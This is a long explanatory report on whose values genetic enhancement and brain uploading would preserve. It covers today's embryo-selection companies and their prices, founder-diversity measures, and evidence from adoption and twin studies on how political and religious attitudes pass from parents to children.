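# Whose values would be carried forward by genetic enhancement and by uploading

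## The two routes and what it means to carry values forward

Genetic enhancement and uploading are two proposed ways to start from humans and make minds more capable than any person now alive. Genetic enhancement means choosing or changing a future child's genome to raise a trait, which in most of these proposals is intelligence. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular person's brain and running a working model of it as software. Clinics already sell a weak form of genetic enhancement, but nobody has uploaded a person.

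Genetic enhancement and uploading both start with particular people, whose genomes or brains somebody has to choose, and both produce minds with opinions about how the world should go. If those minds become as influential as their advocates hope, it will matter a lot whose opinions they hold.

### How genetic enhancement would work

Researchers compare the genomes of large numbers of people with their test results to estimate the small effect of each genetic variant. Adding up those effects for one genome gives a polygenic score, a prediction of the trait. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, cites a score that accounts for more than 12% of the variation in IQ between people.

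The simplest use of such a score is embryo selection, in which a clinic makes several embryos by in-vitro fertilisation, tests them, and implants the one with the preferred scores. The gain is limited because the best of a few siblings is seldom far above the rest. Under stronger proposals, laboratories would construct the genome instead. They might edit variants into stem cells, select individual chromosomes, or take cells through repeated rounds of the division that produces sperm and eggs, keeping the best each time.

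The stronger proposals rely on a simple calculation. If a score accounts for a share R² of the variation in a trait, it correlates with the trait at R, and a genome k standard deviations above the mean on the score should on average give a person about k × R standard deviations above the mean on the trait. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread; on IQ tests it is 15 points.) Benson-Tilsen rounds an R² of 12% down to one ninth, which makes R one third, and supposes 10 standard deviations of selection on the score. The expected gain is then about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points, if the effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. This is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's stated goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Reaching that goal would require better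 scores, stronger selection or parents who start well above average.

A cell with the right genome also needs the right chemical marks to develop into a healthy baby. Sperm, eggs and early embryos carry these marks, which control which genes are active, but nobody fully understands how to set them in a laboratory-made cell. Benson-Tilsen identifies this as the main bottleneck. After that come an ordinary pregnancy, childhood and adolescence. The baby is born with no convictions and will take a couple of decades to form them.

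### How uploading would work

Uploading, by contrast, starts with an adult. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Modellers then build software neurons and synapses to match the diagram, tune them until they fire as the recorded neurons did, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body.

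Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as something that only has to produce the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation has to produce them by the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary model would presumably handle values the same way, repeating the diarist's recorded opinions and guessing at the rest.

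Research toward uploading has made progress but is still very far from uploading a human being. Several complete connectomes of adult fruit flies exist. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. As of late 2025, no method could record single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether someone's personality would survive the process, which is the question that matters most here.

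A running emulation would have powers that no biological person has. Benson-Tilsen lists faster processing, readable internals, experiments on individual components, and forking (splitting one running mind into several). Bradley and Saad (2025) add in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that emulations would take vastly more computation to develop than to run, so whoever made the first good one would profit by selling copies in bulk.

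### Why some people want either

Most of the people discussed here are motivated by fear of the alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it aims compatible with human ones (the alignment problem). *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the problem is solvable but beyond the people now working on it. They say AI cannot safely do the work, since an AI clever enough to solve the problem is clever enough to be dangerous, but somewhat smarter humans might manage it. In their phrase, humans come "pre-aligned", and the cleverest have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else.

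*If Anyone Builds It* makes enhancement conditional on the companies building advanced AI stopping first, because enhanced people would need years or decades to work. Its *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers the title's question with a flat no. Benson-Tilsen, who shares the diagnosis, puts most hope in engineering the genomes of future children. He is much warier of emulation, partly because a half-successful project could hand AI developers a major advance. Uploading also has supporters. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people expect brain-based AI to be easier to align because its architecture would mirror ours. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, also mentions the idea that emulations might serve as a "ground-truth" for human values.

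The terms "pre-aligned" and "ground-truth" don't settle whose values would be carried forward. A new mind can have thoroughly human motives and still hold the politics of one family, country or research laboratory. An emulation would be evidence about the values of the particular person scanned. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. They grant that people may reasonably worry about a power grab by the enhanced. They think the problem is tractable if the people concerned "start out visibly altruistic and charitable" and work within good institutions, though someone would have to decide who looks altruistic.

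### What counts as a value

In this report, values are what a person cares about and thinks right, including moral convictions, political attitudes, and the things for which they would give up money or comfort. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which values are abstract goals that hold across situations, while attitudes and norms concern particular actions. The broader sense suits this subject better because people who worry about whose values will prevail are usually worried about laws and votes as well as abstract goals.

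Ability, unlike values, is the power to get what one wants, and two people with identical IQ scores can want opposite things. Polygenic scores for intelligence target ability, as would most of the software improvements that people imagine for emulations.

Temperament is harder to separate from values. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness to illustrate the difference between traits and values. Someone has the trait if they tend to act kindly, and holds the value if being kind is a goal that matters to them. Traits and values often occur together, are about equally heritable and share some genetic influences. Some psychologists regard values as little more than surface expressions of traits. But values are more closely related to voting and religiosity, and traits to emotional well-being.

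Lake and colleagues tested whether values and traits differ in how they persist. They measured 20 values in 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019, and did the same for 15 traits in 2,424 of them. Values tended to be more stable the more important they were to someone, while traits were about as stable whether strong or weak. The study covered only two years, and fewer than four in ten of the people who answered the first values survey completed the last, with older and more rule-abiding people more likely to stay. Still, the result is evidence against treating values and traits as the same thing. Because the two overlap, though, parents or officials who select embryos for an agreeable temperament could shift the next generation's values without meaning to.

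### Where values can narrow or change

The range of human values carried forward can shrink with the choice of founders, the people whose genomes or scanned brains the new minds start from. Genetic enhancement is usually pictured as millions of couples each choosing for themselves, but a government could run a whole birth programme from a small pool of donors. Uploading is usually pictured as starting with a few volunteers picked by whoever owns the scanner, but a project could recruit people the way courts recruit juries. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that access is the deciding factor for any technology that amplifies human intelligence. If only a small group has access, a morally deviant minority may capture the technology, or the group's morals may drift away from everyone else's. If access is wide, the majority is better able to restrain deviants.

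Counting founders is a poor measure of breadth when some of them leave far more descendants or copies than others. People who manage zoo populations and rare breeds have the same trouble. Lacy (1989), in *Analysis of founder representation in pedigrees*, introduced the "founder equivalent" to deal with it: the number of equally contributing founders that would produce the same genetic diversity as the population in question. Breeders also know this as the effective number of founders, and the formula, which appears in *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse*, is

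N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where n is the actual number of founders and pᵢ is the share of the population that comes from founder i. For horses, that share is the probability that a gene picked at random traces back to the founder. For emulations it would be the share belonging to one copy clan, meaning all the copies of one scanned person. When every founder contributes equally, N_eff equals n. It falls towards 1 as a single founder comes to dominate.

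The measure, borrowed from horse breeding, assumes that founders are unrelated, which is probably false even for horses, according to the horse study. The equivalent problem for human values is that founders may already agree with one another, yet a thousand members of the same political party would still count as a thousand separate founders. For enhanced children, the measure also tracks only ancestry, which is not the only source of their values.

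The second point at which breadth can be lost is when values form. An enhanced child picks up values over many years from parents, other adults and peers, a process researchers call cultural transmission, with genes playing some part. An upload skips this process and starts with the convictions of the adult who was scanned, if the scan captured them. Founders of uploads therefore pass on their values almost directly, while parents of enhanced children pass on some genes and provide a household. But a hundred thousand enhanced children with a hundred thousand sets of parents could still end up with similar values if one institution raised them all.

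Values can also change afterwards. Ordinary adults change their minds, mostly slowly. Some changes are value drift, in which a person or population comes to care about things in a way that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Benson-Tilsen thinks this danger is much greater with emulations than with the other methods. The opposite failure is value lock-in, in which one group's values become so fixed that later people cannot revise them.

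Bradley and Saad's thought experiment contains both. They imagine a company that builds an emulation, Emma, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as a blend of their averaged parameters, so she is nobody's upload, and recruiting widely has added no variety because the result is a single mind. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, engineers erase her memory and adjust her parameters. They roll her back to earlier, more productive states, instil an aversion to reflecting on her own values, and then sell copies. Bradley and Saad designed the story to include as many wrongs as possible, not as a forecast. But the company's methods require only a mind that runs as software, and parents and schools have nothing comparable.

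### Two standards of preservation

Whether Emma's volunteers had their values preserved depends on what counts as preservation. A content standard requires future minds to care about roughly what people care about today, in roughly the same proportions. A process standard requires a broad range of people to keep forming and revising their values, whatever values they end up with.

The content standard reflects a real intuition. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who think a great future must have recognisably human values. To them, a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if those successors reflected on morality at length and did nothing offensive. The process standard draws on the observation that values have always changed. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin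 and Osindero (2026) model how norms might develop in populations that use AI heavily, and warn of lock-in where the AI's values do not adapt as people's do. The worry applies equally to a population of emulations whose values cannot change.

The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose someone had scanned a perfect cross-section of English adults in 1700 and run them ever since, with Emma's aversion to reflection installed. They would still hold the views of 1700 on blasphemy, wives and the slave trade, in the original proportions. Judged from 1700, this would be a complete success by the content standard but a complete failure by the process standard, and the effective number of founders could be arbitrarily high. The English people alive today fail by the content standard and succeed by the process standard.

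Both standards have problems. Today's values conflict, so preserving their content means preserving those conflicts, along with any values our descendants would have come to regret. The process standard permits an outcome that nearly everyone now alive would hate, provided enough people arrived at it in the right way, and it requires some way to tell revision from tampering. Asking whether the earlier self would have endorsed the change is a start, but a devout eighteen-year-old may dread losing a faith that the same person, at forty, is glad to have left. A more workable test may be whether the person could have stopped the change while it was happening, which Emma could not do.

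## Parents who select embryos today

The customers of today's embryo-selection companies are the first parents to choose among embryos by polygenic score, which makes them, in a small way, the first founders. There are only hundreds of them so far, but their circumstances give some idea of who buys such a service first, and a short calculation shows how much choice they actually have.

### What the companies sell

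In 2019, Genomic Prediction became the first company to sell polygenic scores for embryos (D'Agostino, *Optimized Offspring*, 2026). For several years, it and its competitor Orchid scored only disease risks and refused to predict traits such as height or IQ. Nucleus Genomics began selling IQ predictions in mid-2025, and Herasight followed about a month later. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives a detailed but not neutral account of this shift. The blogger had used Orchid's and Herasight's services, started writing because Herasight asked for a post about its white paper, and conceded that the post probably reflects Herasight's view better than its competitors'.

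Parents receive a report on each embryo, based on DNA from a few cells of the part that would become the placenta. The companies that sell these reports differ mainly in what the reports cover, as NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes, and in what they charge.

| Company | What it scores | Reported price | Source for price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Disease risks | $3,250 for five embryos (2025) | Astral Codex Ten |
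| Orchid | Disease risks | $2,500 per embryo (2026) | D'Agostino |
| Nucleus | Disease risks, height, body mass index, IQ, eye and hair colour, baldness, acne, left-handedness | About $40,000, including IVF (2026) | D'Agostino |
| Herasight | Disease risks, height, body mass index, longevity, IQ | $53,250 (2025) | Astral Codex Ten |

Except in the Nucleus package, parents pay for IVF separately, starting at around $15,000 a cycle in the United States.

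The table has no scores for personality or attitudes. Neither NPR nor Astral Codex Ten lists a score for kindness, religiosity or political outlook, and the shorter list in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) doesn't either. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that nobody sells such scores. The closest is probably Nucleus's score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which at least concerns behaviour. Personality scores may not be far off. In *Creating Future People* (2024), the philosopher Anomaly expects that parents will "soon" be able to select for traits such as conscientiousness. Anomaly went to work for Herasight.

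In May 2026 the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. Even 500 babies would be about one in 7,000 of the children born in the United States in a year.

Professional bodies mostly want fewer parents to select embryos using polygenic scores, but their positions don't bind companies or couples. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and that clinics should not offer it for now. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also considers the scores unreliable. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided, and an opinion piece in Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before it is used on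 embryos.

Some countries restrict how parents may select embryos. Choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ is legal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, according to MDLinx's *Increase a baby's IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?*. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Nucleus Genomics*, the company limits some of its services in Britain and India because both countries forbid selection for certain characteristics. By March 2026 it had also expanded to Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Such bans may be hard to enforce, since genetic data is easier to send across a border than an embryo. Half a million British volunteers gave their DNA to the research database UK Biobank, which companies have used to build and test IQ scores, yet British parents may not select embryos by those scores.

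### Who buys it

NPR gives no breakdown of customers by income, education, religion or country, so the only clues to who they are come from their bills and the few who have spoken publicly.

Most people can't afford to select embryos. One IVF cycle costs about $27,500 with Orchid's scores for five embryos, or about $68,000 with Herasight's scores at the 2025 price. Only 2–3% of American babies come from IVF, so most other parents would have to go through it solely to get embryos to choose from. The woman would take hormones for weeks and have minor surgery, with a fair chance of having to start again.

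The customers who spoke to NPR sound fairly ordinary. Christian Ward, a tax accountant in Las Vegas, has type 1 diabetes and mainly wants to spare a child the disease. His wife, Julia, is a nurse practitioner. Max Reilly, of British Columbia, went to Herasight mostly because he feared Alzheimer's disease, but he and his wife would also like the smartest children they can have.

Parents who write about selecting their embryos are a more unusual group. Metacelsus (2026), in *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, argues for giving heart disease less weight in the choice, because doctors will probably treat it much better by the time a boy born in 2027 reaches middle age. Another customer, in *My Family's Embryo Selection Process*, describes a video call with the company's statistician and says the family would not have gone ahead without knowing three people in genetics whose judgement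 they trusted. The Astral Codex Ten post describes an industry conference where most attendees were having their own children through IVF. People who blog about their embryos are not a random sample even of customers, but it makes sense that a new, expensive service that is hard to check would first attract people with money who know a geneticist.

Nucleus has looked for customers further afield. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) describes the company's advertisements in the New York subway in autumn 2025, which used slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel thinks they suited a city where parents already compete for places at elite preschools.

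Most of the genetic data comes from people of European descent, and the scores work less well for everyone else. In figures from Herasight that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, a family with five embryos and no history of diabetes can cut a child's risk of the disease by 47% if they are European and by 29% if they are African, though both would pay the same price. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* also warns that there is little guarantee the predictions hold for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe.

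Today's users are not representative of parents in general. They are richer, probably more trusting of genetics, and more likely to be of European descent. They are also presumably less religious in at least one respect, since anyone who believes an embryo has the moral standing of a child has a strong reason to refuse a procedure that creates several and implants one. These accounts contain no information about how they vote or what they think is right and wrong.

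The same group looks quite broad when measured by the effective number of founders. If 300 parents contributed equally to the selected children, the number would be 300, far more than the handful of volunteers usually imagined for uploading. Each couple also chooses only among its own embryos, so within this group no one's genes spread at the expense of another's. Sadeghi, who runs Nucleus, told NPR that parents want a baby who is "like a better version of themselves". That would preserve the differences between families, as well as whatever they have in common because they could all afford embryo selection.

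The companies may narrow the choice more than the parents do. Parents who receive dozens of scores for each embryo need a way to combine them, so Genomic Prediction and Herasight offer an overall ranking by health or longevity. Someone at the company has to decide how bad each disease is compared with the others. Metacelsus questions the weights, but many parents will take the embryo at the top. If two or three companies served everyone and included IQ or temperament in the ranking, a few employees' idea of a good child could influence millions of births without any coercion.

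### How much control five embryos give

A couple's embryos are potential siblings, so they differ less genetically than strangers do. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so the standard deviation of a polygenic score among one couple's embryos is about √½, or 0.71, of that in the population. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top-scoring embryo of five should give a child who scores about 1.16 × 0.71 = 0.82 population standard deviations above the couple's average.

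As with the stronger methods, multiplying by R turns a gain on the score into a smaller gain in the trait itself. Putting the two steps together gives

gain = Eₙ × √(R² / 2)

where Eₙ is the expected highest value of n draws from a standard bell curve and R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains. For five embryos and a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, the gain is 1.16 × √0.06, or about 0.28 standard deviations. That is 4.3 IQ points more than the couple could expect from an embryo picked at random.

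No company sells a score for attitudes, so the last column below applies the formula to a hypothetical score that explains 2% of the variance. Even 2% may be too high. According to Astral Codex Ten, the leading published score for ADHD uses 2.3 million variants and explains about 1%.

| Embryos to choose from | Eₙ | Gain in IQ (score explains 12%) | Gain in an attitude (score explains 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
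| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | 0.06 SD |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 points | 0.12 SD |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 points | 0.15 SD |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 points | 0.25 SD |

A gain of 0.12 standard deviations would move a child from the middle of the population on, say, support for the death penalty to about the 55th percentile, a change few parents would notice. Hardly any couple has a hundred embryos now, but Anomaly expects that laboratories will eventually make eggs from ordinary cells such as blood cells, which would remove the limit. Even then, going from five embryos to a hundred would only slightly more than double the gain.

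The real gain is likely to be smaller than the formula suggests, for several reasons. The best embryo may fail to implant. Parents usually care about more than one trait, and if they give equal weight to IQ and an unrelated attitude, they can expect only about 71% of the gain in each, or 3 points and 0.08 standard deviations. The score may also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that the best published scores explain up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Part of that reflects differences between families, such as the homes that parents with certain genes tend to provide, which don't help in choosing between embryos who would grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten suggests discounting Genomic Prediction's disease figures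 by 20–25% for this reason. A similar discount would reduce the expected gain from 4.3 IQ points to about 3.3.

The companies claim larger gains. In mid-2025 Herasight's calculator predicted a gain of 5.9 points from five embryos, which by the formula requires a score that explains about 23% of the variance. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's newest model, from September 2026, explained about 19% of the variation among siblings in a test on some 40,000 people of European ancestry. For five embryos, Nucleus gives an expected difference of 10.8 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring. The expected gain over a random embryo is half that, 5.4 points, which matches the formula's result for 19%. All of these figures come from statistical models. Nobody has yet measured the adult IQ of anyone selected by polygenic score, because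 the first such baby made the news only in 2021.

An average gain of a few points also leaves a great deal to chance. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a score that explains 12% of the variance will correctly pick the brighter of two siblings about 61% of the time, and one that explains 19% will do so about 64% of the time. For an attitude with the same correlation between siblings, a score that explains 2% of the variance would be right about 54% of the time. Radar Digital reports that in September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. This finding is consistent with the company being right about the average gain, since a score can raise the average and still often pick the wrong embryo in a particular family.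 Nucleus said that it would appeal.

The effect of attitude scores on a whole population would depend on whether parents selected for the same attitude. If every family chose from five embryos and favoured the same attitude, the next generation's average would shift by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but could decide a close election. Parents seem more likely to favour their own side. The average would then stay the same, but the children of the two camps would end up 0.23 standard deviations further apart than without selection. Choosing embryos is at present a very small part of what can be done to shape a child's values deliberately.

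### Whether access would stay exclusive

Embryo selection as it stands gives little reason to fear that rich parents will have cleverer children who then run things according to their parents' values. Suppose 3% of parents, otherwise average, use it to raise their children's IQs by 4.3 points. The share of those children with an IQ above 130 would nearly double, from 2.3% to 4.3%, but they would still make up less than 6% of everyone above that level.

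Suppose the same 3% had access to stronger methods that produced the 50-point gain in Benson-Tilsen's worked example, with the usual spread around the new average. Their children would make up about 55% of everyone above 130 on today's scale and about 93% of everyone above 145. While exclusive access to today's methods is a minor injustice, exclusive access to these stronger ones would concentrate power enormously if high ability leads to influence.

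Advocates generally reply that the price will fall. Astral Codex Ten points out that sequencing a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now, and that a score is cheap to copy once someone has worked it out. Free scores already exist, though they are much worse than the commercial ones. But the American price of IVF has barely fallen in 25 years. IVF is cheaper elsewhere. A comment on the LessWrong post *The practical guide to superbabies* gives a price of about €3,300 at a clinic in Brno, in the Czech Republic, but the commenter didn't know whether the clinic offered screening or would let patients move the embryos.

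Governments could pay for embryo selection instead. Israel already offers free IVF to anyone who wants it, and Astral Codex Ten argues that states should cover selection too, because healthier citizens would save them money. The simplest version would be a general voucher. One IVF cycle with Genomic Prediction's scores for five embryos costs $18,250, so vouchers for the roughly 3.6 million births a year in the United States would cost about $66 billion, not counting failed cycles. The state would also have to decide which scores to cover. If it paid for disease scores but not IQ scores, only the rich would go on buying IQ scores. Officials who funded some personality scores and not others would be influencing the next generation's temperament.

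Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* says that Benson-Tilsen's ideal future includes technology that is "widely accessible and affordable". Benson-Tilsen's main policy proposal, however, concerns freedom more than money. Benson-Tilsen's *The principle of genomic liberty* holds that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes without state interference, though Benson-Tilsen admits to knowing next to nothing about law. The proposal allows exceptions, such as for choices that are clearly very unsafe or that would do extreme harm to other citizens. It gives stronger protection to some choices, including leaving a child's genome alone and passing on one's own traits.

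The protection for passing on one's own traits affects the range of values, because the traits on Benson-Tilsen's list include being politically conservative or liberal, and God-fearing or atheistic. The main reason for protecting them is that no group should disappear against its will because the law stopped it from renewing itself. The proposal would also let states ban choices that severely impair a child's ability to communicate, such as making children so obedient that they can't say anything without permission. Benson-Tilsen reasons that children will grow up and report on what their parents chose, and that later parents can learn from those reports. This comes close to the process standard of preservation, because it depends on each generation being able to object. The principle doesn't protect a state that makes children itself, so other countries could restrict a centrally run programme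 as much as they liked.

But a right against interference doesn't give anyone the money for IVF. Benson-Tilsen treats access to the technology as a separate right, in the same spirit as genomic liberty but not part of it. The two rights can conflict. A government might want to hold back strong IQ enhancement until everyone could afford it, and genomic liberty would seem to forbid that, since it specifically protects parents who want a more intelligent child. Under this principle, a government that wanted equal access would have to fund it before the stronger methods had been on sale for long.

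Even free access would leave out the families who refuse. Benson-Tilsen expects that some religious people will never accept a technology that creates and destroys embryos, and would give them a very strong right not to use it. That right would not preserve their influence. If four-fifths of parents took the 50-point gain at public expense and the rest declined on principle, the children of those who declined would be a fifth of the population but less than 1% of the people with an IQ above 130.

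## Where children's values come from: evidence from adoptive and biological families

Whether it matters whose children fill the top of the ability range depends partly on how far those children would share their parents' values. It is hard to tell from ordinary families where children's values come from, because the same two people supply the genes and raise the child. If devout parents have devout children, the cause could be heredity, churchgoing or both. In adoptive families, one couple supplies the genes and another raises the child, so researchers can tell the two influences apart.

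### Political attitudes in adoptive families

Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. A long-running Minnesota project had recruited the families between 1998 and 2004, when the children were about 15. The adopted children had joined their families before the age of two, at under five months on average, and many came from abroad. Parents and children answered questions on seven attitudes: political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism (as listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*).

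An adopted child is no closer genetically to the adoptive parents than to any other strangers. If the child grows up to think like them, the resemblance must come from something after birth, provided that the agency didn't match babies to similar parents. Agencies could hardly have done so with babies from abroad, since they knew little about the birth parents. Children in biological families can resemble their parents for either reason. The simplest way to put the comparison into numbers is a regression:

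child's attitude = a + b₁B + b₂P + b₃(B × P)

where P is the average of the two parents' attitudes, and B is 1 if they are the child's biological parents and 0 if they adopted the child. Among adoptees, each unit of difference between parents goes with b₂ units of difference between children, so b₂ measures the effect of upbringing. In biological families the figure is b₂ + b₃, and the extra b₃ measures what parents pass on before birth, which is mostly genes. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that b₂ is 0.2 and b₃ is 0.4 for religiousness. Parents one standard deviation more religious than average would then have adopted children 0.2 standard deviations above average and biological children 0.6 above.

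Willoughby and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to the same kind of comparison. For most of the seven attitudes, they found that both mothers and fathers influenced their children through genes and upbringing. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of upbringing were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. Parents and children resembled each other strongly in both adoptive and biological families, even though the children had been adults for over a decade and some earlier twin research had suggested that parents' influence wears off once children leave home.

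Genes matter a lot for religiousness, even though many parents try hard to teach it. Religiousness here presumably means how devout someone is, rather than which religion they follow. If Lutherans in Minnesota adopt a baby from another continent, and the child is devout by temperament, the child will most likely become a devout Lutheran.

The effect of upbringing in this design also includes more than what parents teach. Parents choose the town, the school and often the church, so a child of left-wing parents may be picking up the views of left-wing neighbours. Agencies also vet adoptive parents, so the homes in the study probably differ from one another less than homes in general do. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of neglectful or fanatical parents.

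Sweden's official records allow a more direct test because researchers can follow adoptees and both sets of parents. In *Pre-birth factors, post-birth factors, and voting*, Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014) found that adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home mattered more for children whose biological mothers did not vote. Voting is more a habit than a value, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the Minnesota findings as a quirk of one small sample.

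Most parents don't pass on their political values, according to PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, which describes research using data mainly from the 1970s, 1980s and 2000s. The underlying paper, *The role of child perception and motivation in political socialization* (2021), treats recognising a parent's political allegiance and wanting to adopt it as separate steps. Children in more political households were better at recognising their parents' allegiance but no keener to adopt it. Children who were close to their parents, or whose parents held strong views, were keener to be like them but no better at knowing what they thought. Education did not improve recognition, and it made children more likely to reject whatever they believed their parents' allegiance to be.

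These failures are compatible with the strong correlations in Minnesota, because the children of left-wing parents can end up further left than other people's children without joining their parents' party. The finding about education is awkward for founders, though, since enhanced children would presumably get a lot of education.

### What twins add

Twin studies divide the differences between people into three parts, which *Nonshared environment* labels A for genes, C for the environment that family members share, and E for everything else. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins on some attitude and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, the usual formulas are

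A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

C = 2r_DZ − r_MZ

E = 1 − r_MZ

C includes any home, school or neighbourhood influence that makes twins alike. E covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including separate friends, illness, luck and mistakes in answering the questionnaire.

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, cite earlier German research on authoritarianism, which they define as a preference for collective security and established conventions over social change. After correction for measurement error, identical twins' authoritarianism scores correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins' at 0.60. The twin-study formulas give estimates of 56% of the variation for genes, 32% for shared environment and 12% for everything else.

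Those percentages assume that couples pair up at random, which is false for politics. The authoritarianism scores of the German twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45. When people marry others like themselves, fraternal twins inherit more similar genes than the formulas assume, and the calculation wrongly attributes the extra similarity to shared environment. If fraternal twins shared 60% of the relevant genetic differences instead of 50%, the same two correlations would imply 70% for genes and 18% for shared environment. Twin studies that ignore marriage patterns therefore tend to overstate parents' influence.

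Estimates vary widely between attitudes. Kandler and colleagues summarise the earlier twin studies of authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, the preference for a society in which some groups rank above others and one's own group does well. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) covers general social and political conservatism in Minnesota twins. *The winding roads to adulthood* includes young adults' concern for the environment.

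| Attitude | Genes | Everything that isn't genetic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 30–50% | 50–70%, of which twins share 10–30 points | Kandler and colleagues |
| Social dominance | About 30% | About 70%, of which twins share about 10 points | Kandler and colleagues |
| Conservatism, whole sample | 57% | 43% | *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* |
| Conservatism, best-informed fifth | 74% | 26% | *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* |
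| Conservatism, less-informed half | 29% | 71% | *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* |
| Environmental concern | 53% | 47% | *The winding roads to adulthood* |

One explanation for the larger genetic share among well-informed people is that they are better at finding the political positions that suit their temperament. Another is that badly informed people answer some questions more or less at random, which lowers the genetic share in that group. If the first explanation is right and enhanced children follow politics as closely as today's best-informed adults, differences between their political views would track their genes more closely than differences between people's views do now. The choice of founders would then matter more.

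Kandler and colleagues also collected new data from 1,440 German families, with twins in three groups whose average ages were 15, 21 and 27. Including parents and other siblings let them account for people's tendency to marry someone similar, and separate what parents pass on from what only twins share. Parents passed on authoritarianism both genetically and non-genetically, but any non-genetic effect on social dominance was negligible. This fits the Minnesota findings, in which upbringing has a lasting effect on some attitudes and little on others. A plausible reason is that obedience and convention come up daily in running a household, while the ranking of social groups doesn't.

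They also found passive gene–environment correlation for authoritarianism. Parents who value obedience pass on genes that incline a child towards it, then raise that child in a home that rewards it. The two influences reinforce each other only because the same people supply both. A child conceived from donors and raised by someone else would, like an adoptee, get genes from one set of people and a home from another.

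Neither the influence of genes nor the reinforcing effect of the home changed significantly as twins moved from adolescence to adulthood, though they had expected genes to matter more and the home less. The environment that only twins share did become more important for authoritarianism, with little effect at 15 and a clear one in the twenties. Perhaps adult twins talk about politics and persuade each other. Each scale had only four questions and fairly low reliability, and the three age groups were different people born in different years, so the age pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

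Other critics doubt the size of the genetic share. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) cites modelling by Feldman and Ramachandran in which adding cultural inheritance sharply lowers the estimated contribution of genes. Wealth, neighbourhood and customs run in families just as genes do, and their effects may be counted as genetic in a model that omits them. The adoption results still suggest a genetic contribution without relying on twins, but they also suggest a cultural one, so the higher figures in the table are probably upper limits.

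### What heritability leaves out

The genetic share in these studies is heritability, which has a narrow definition:

h² = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

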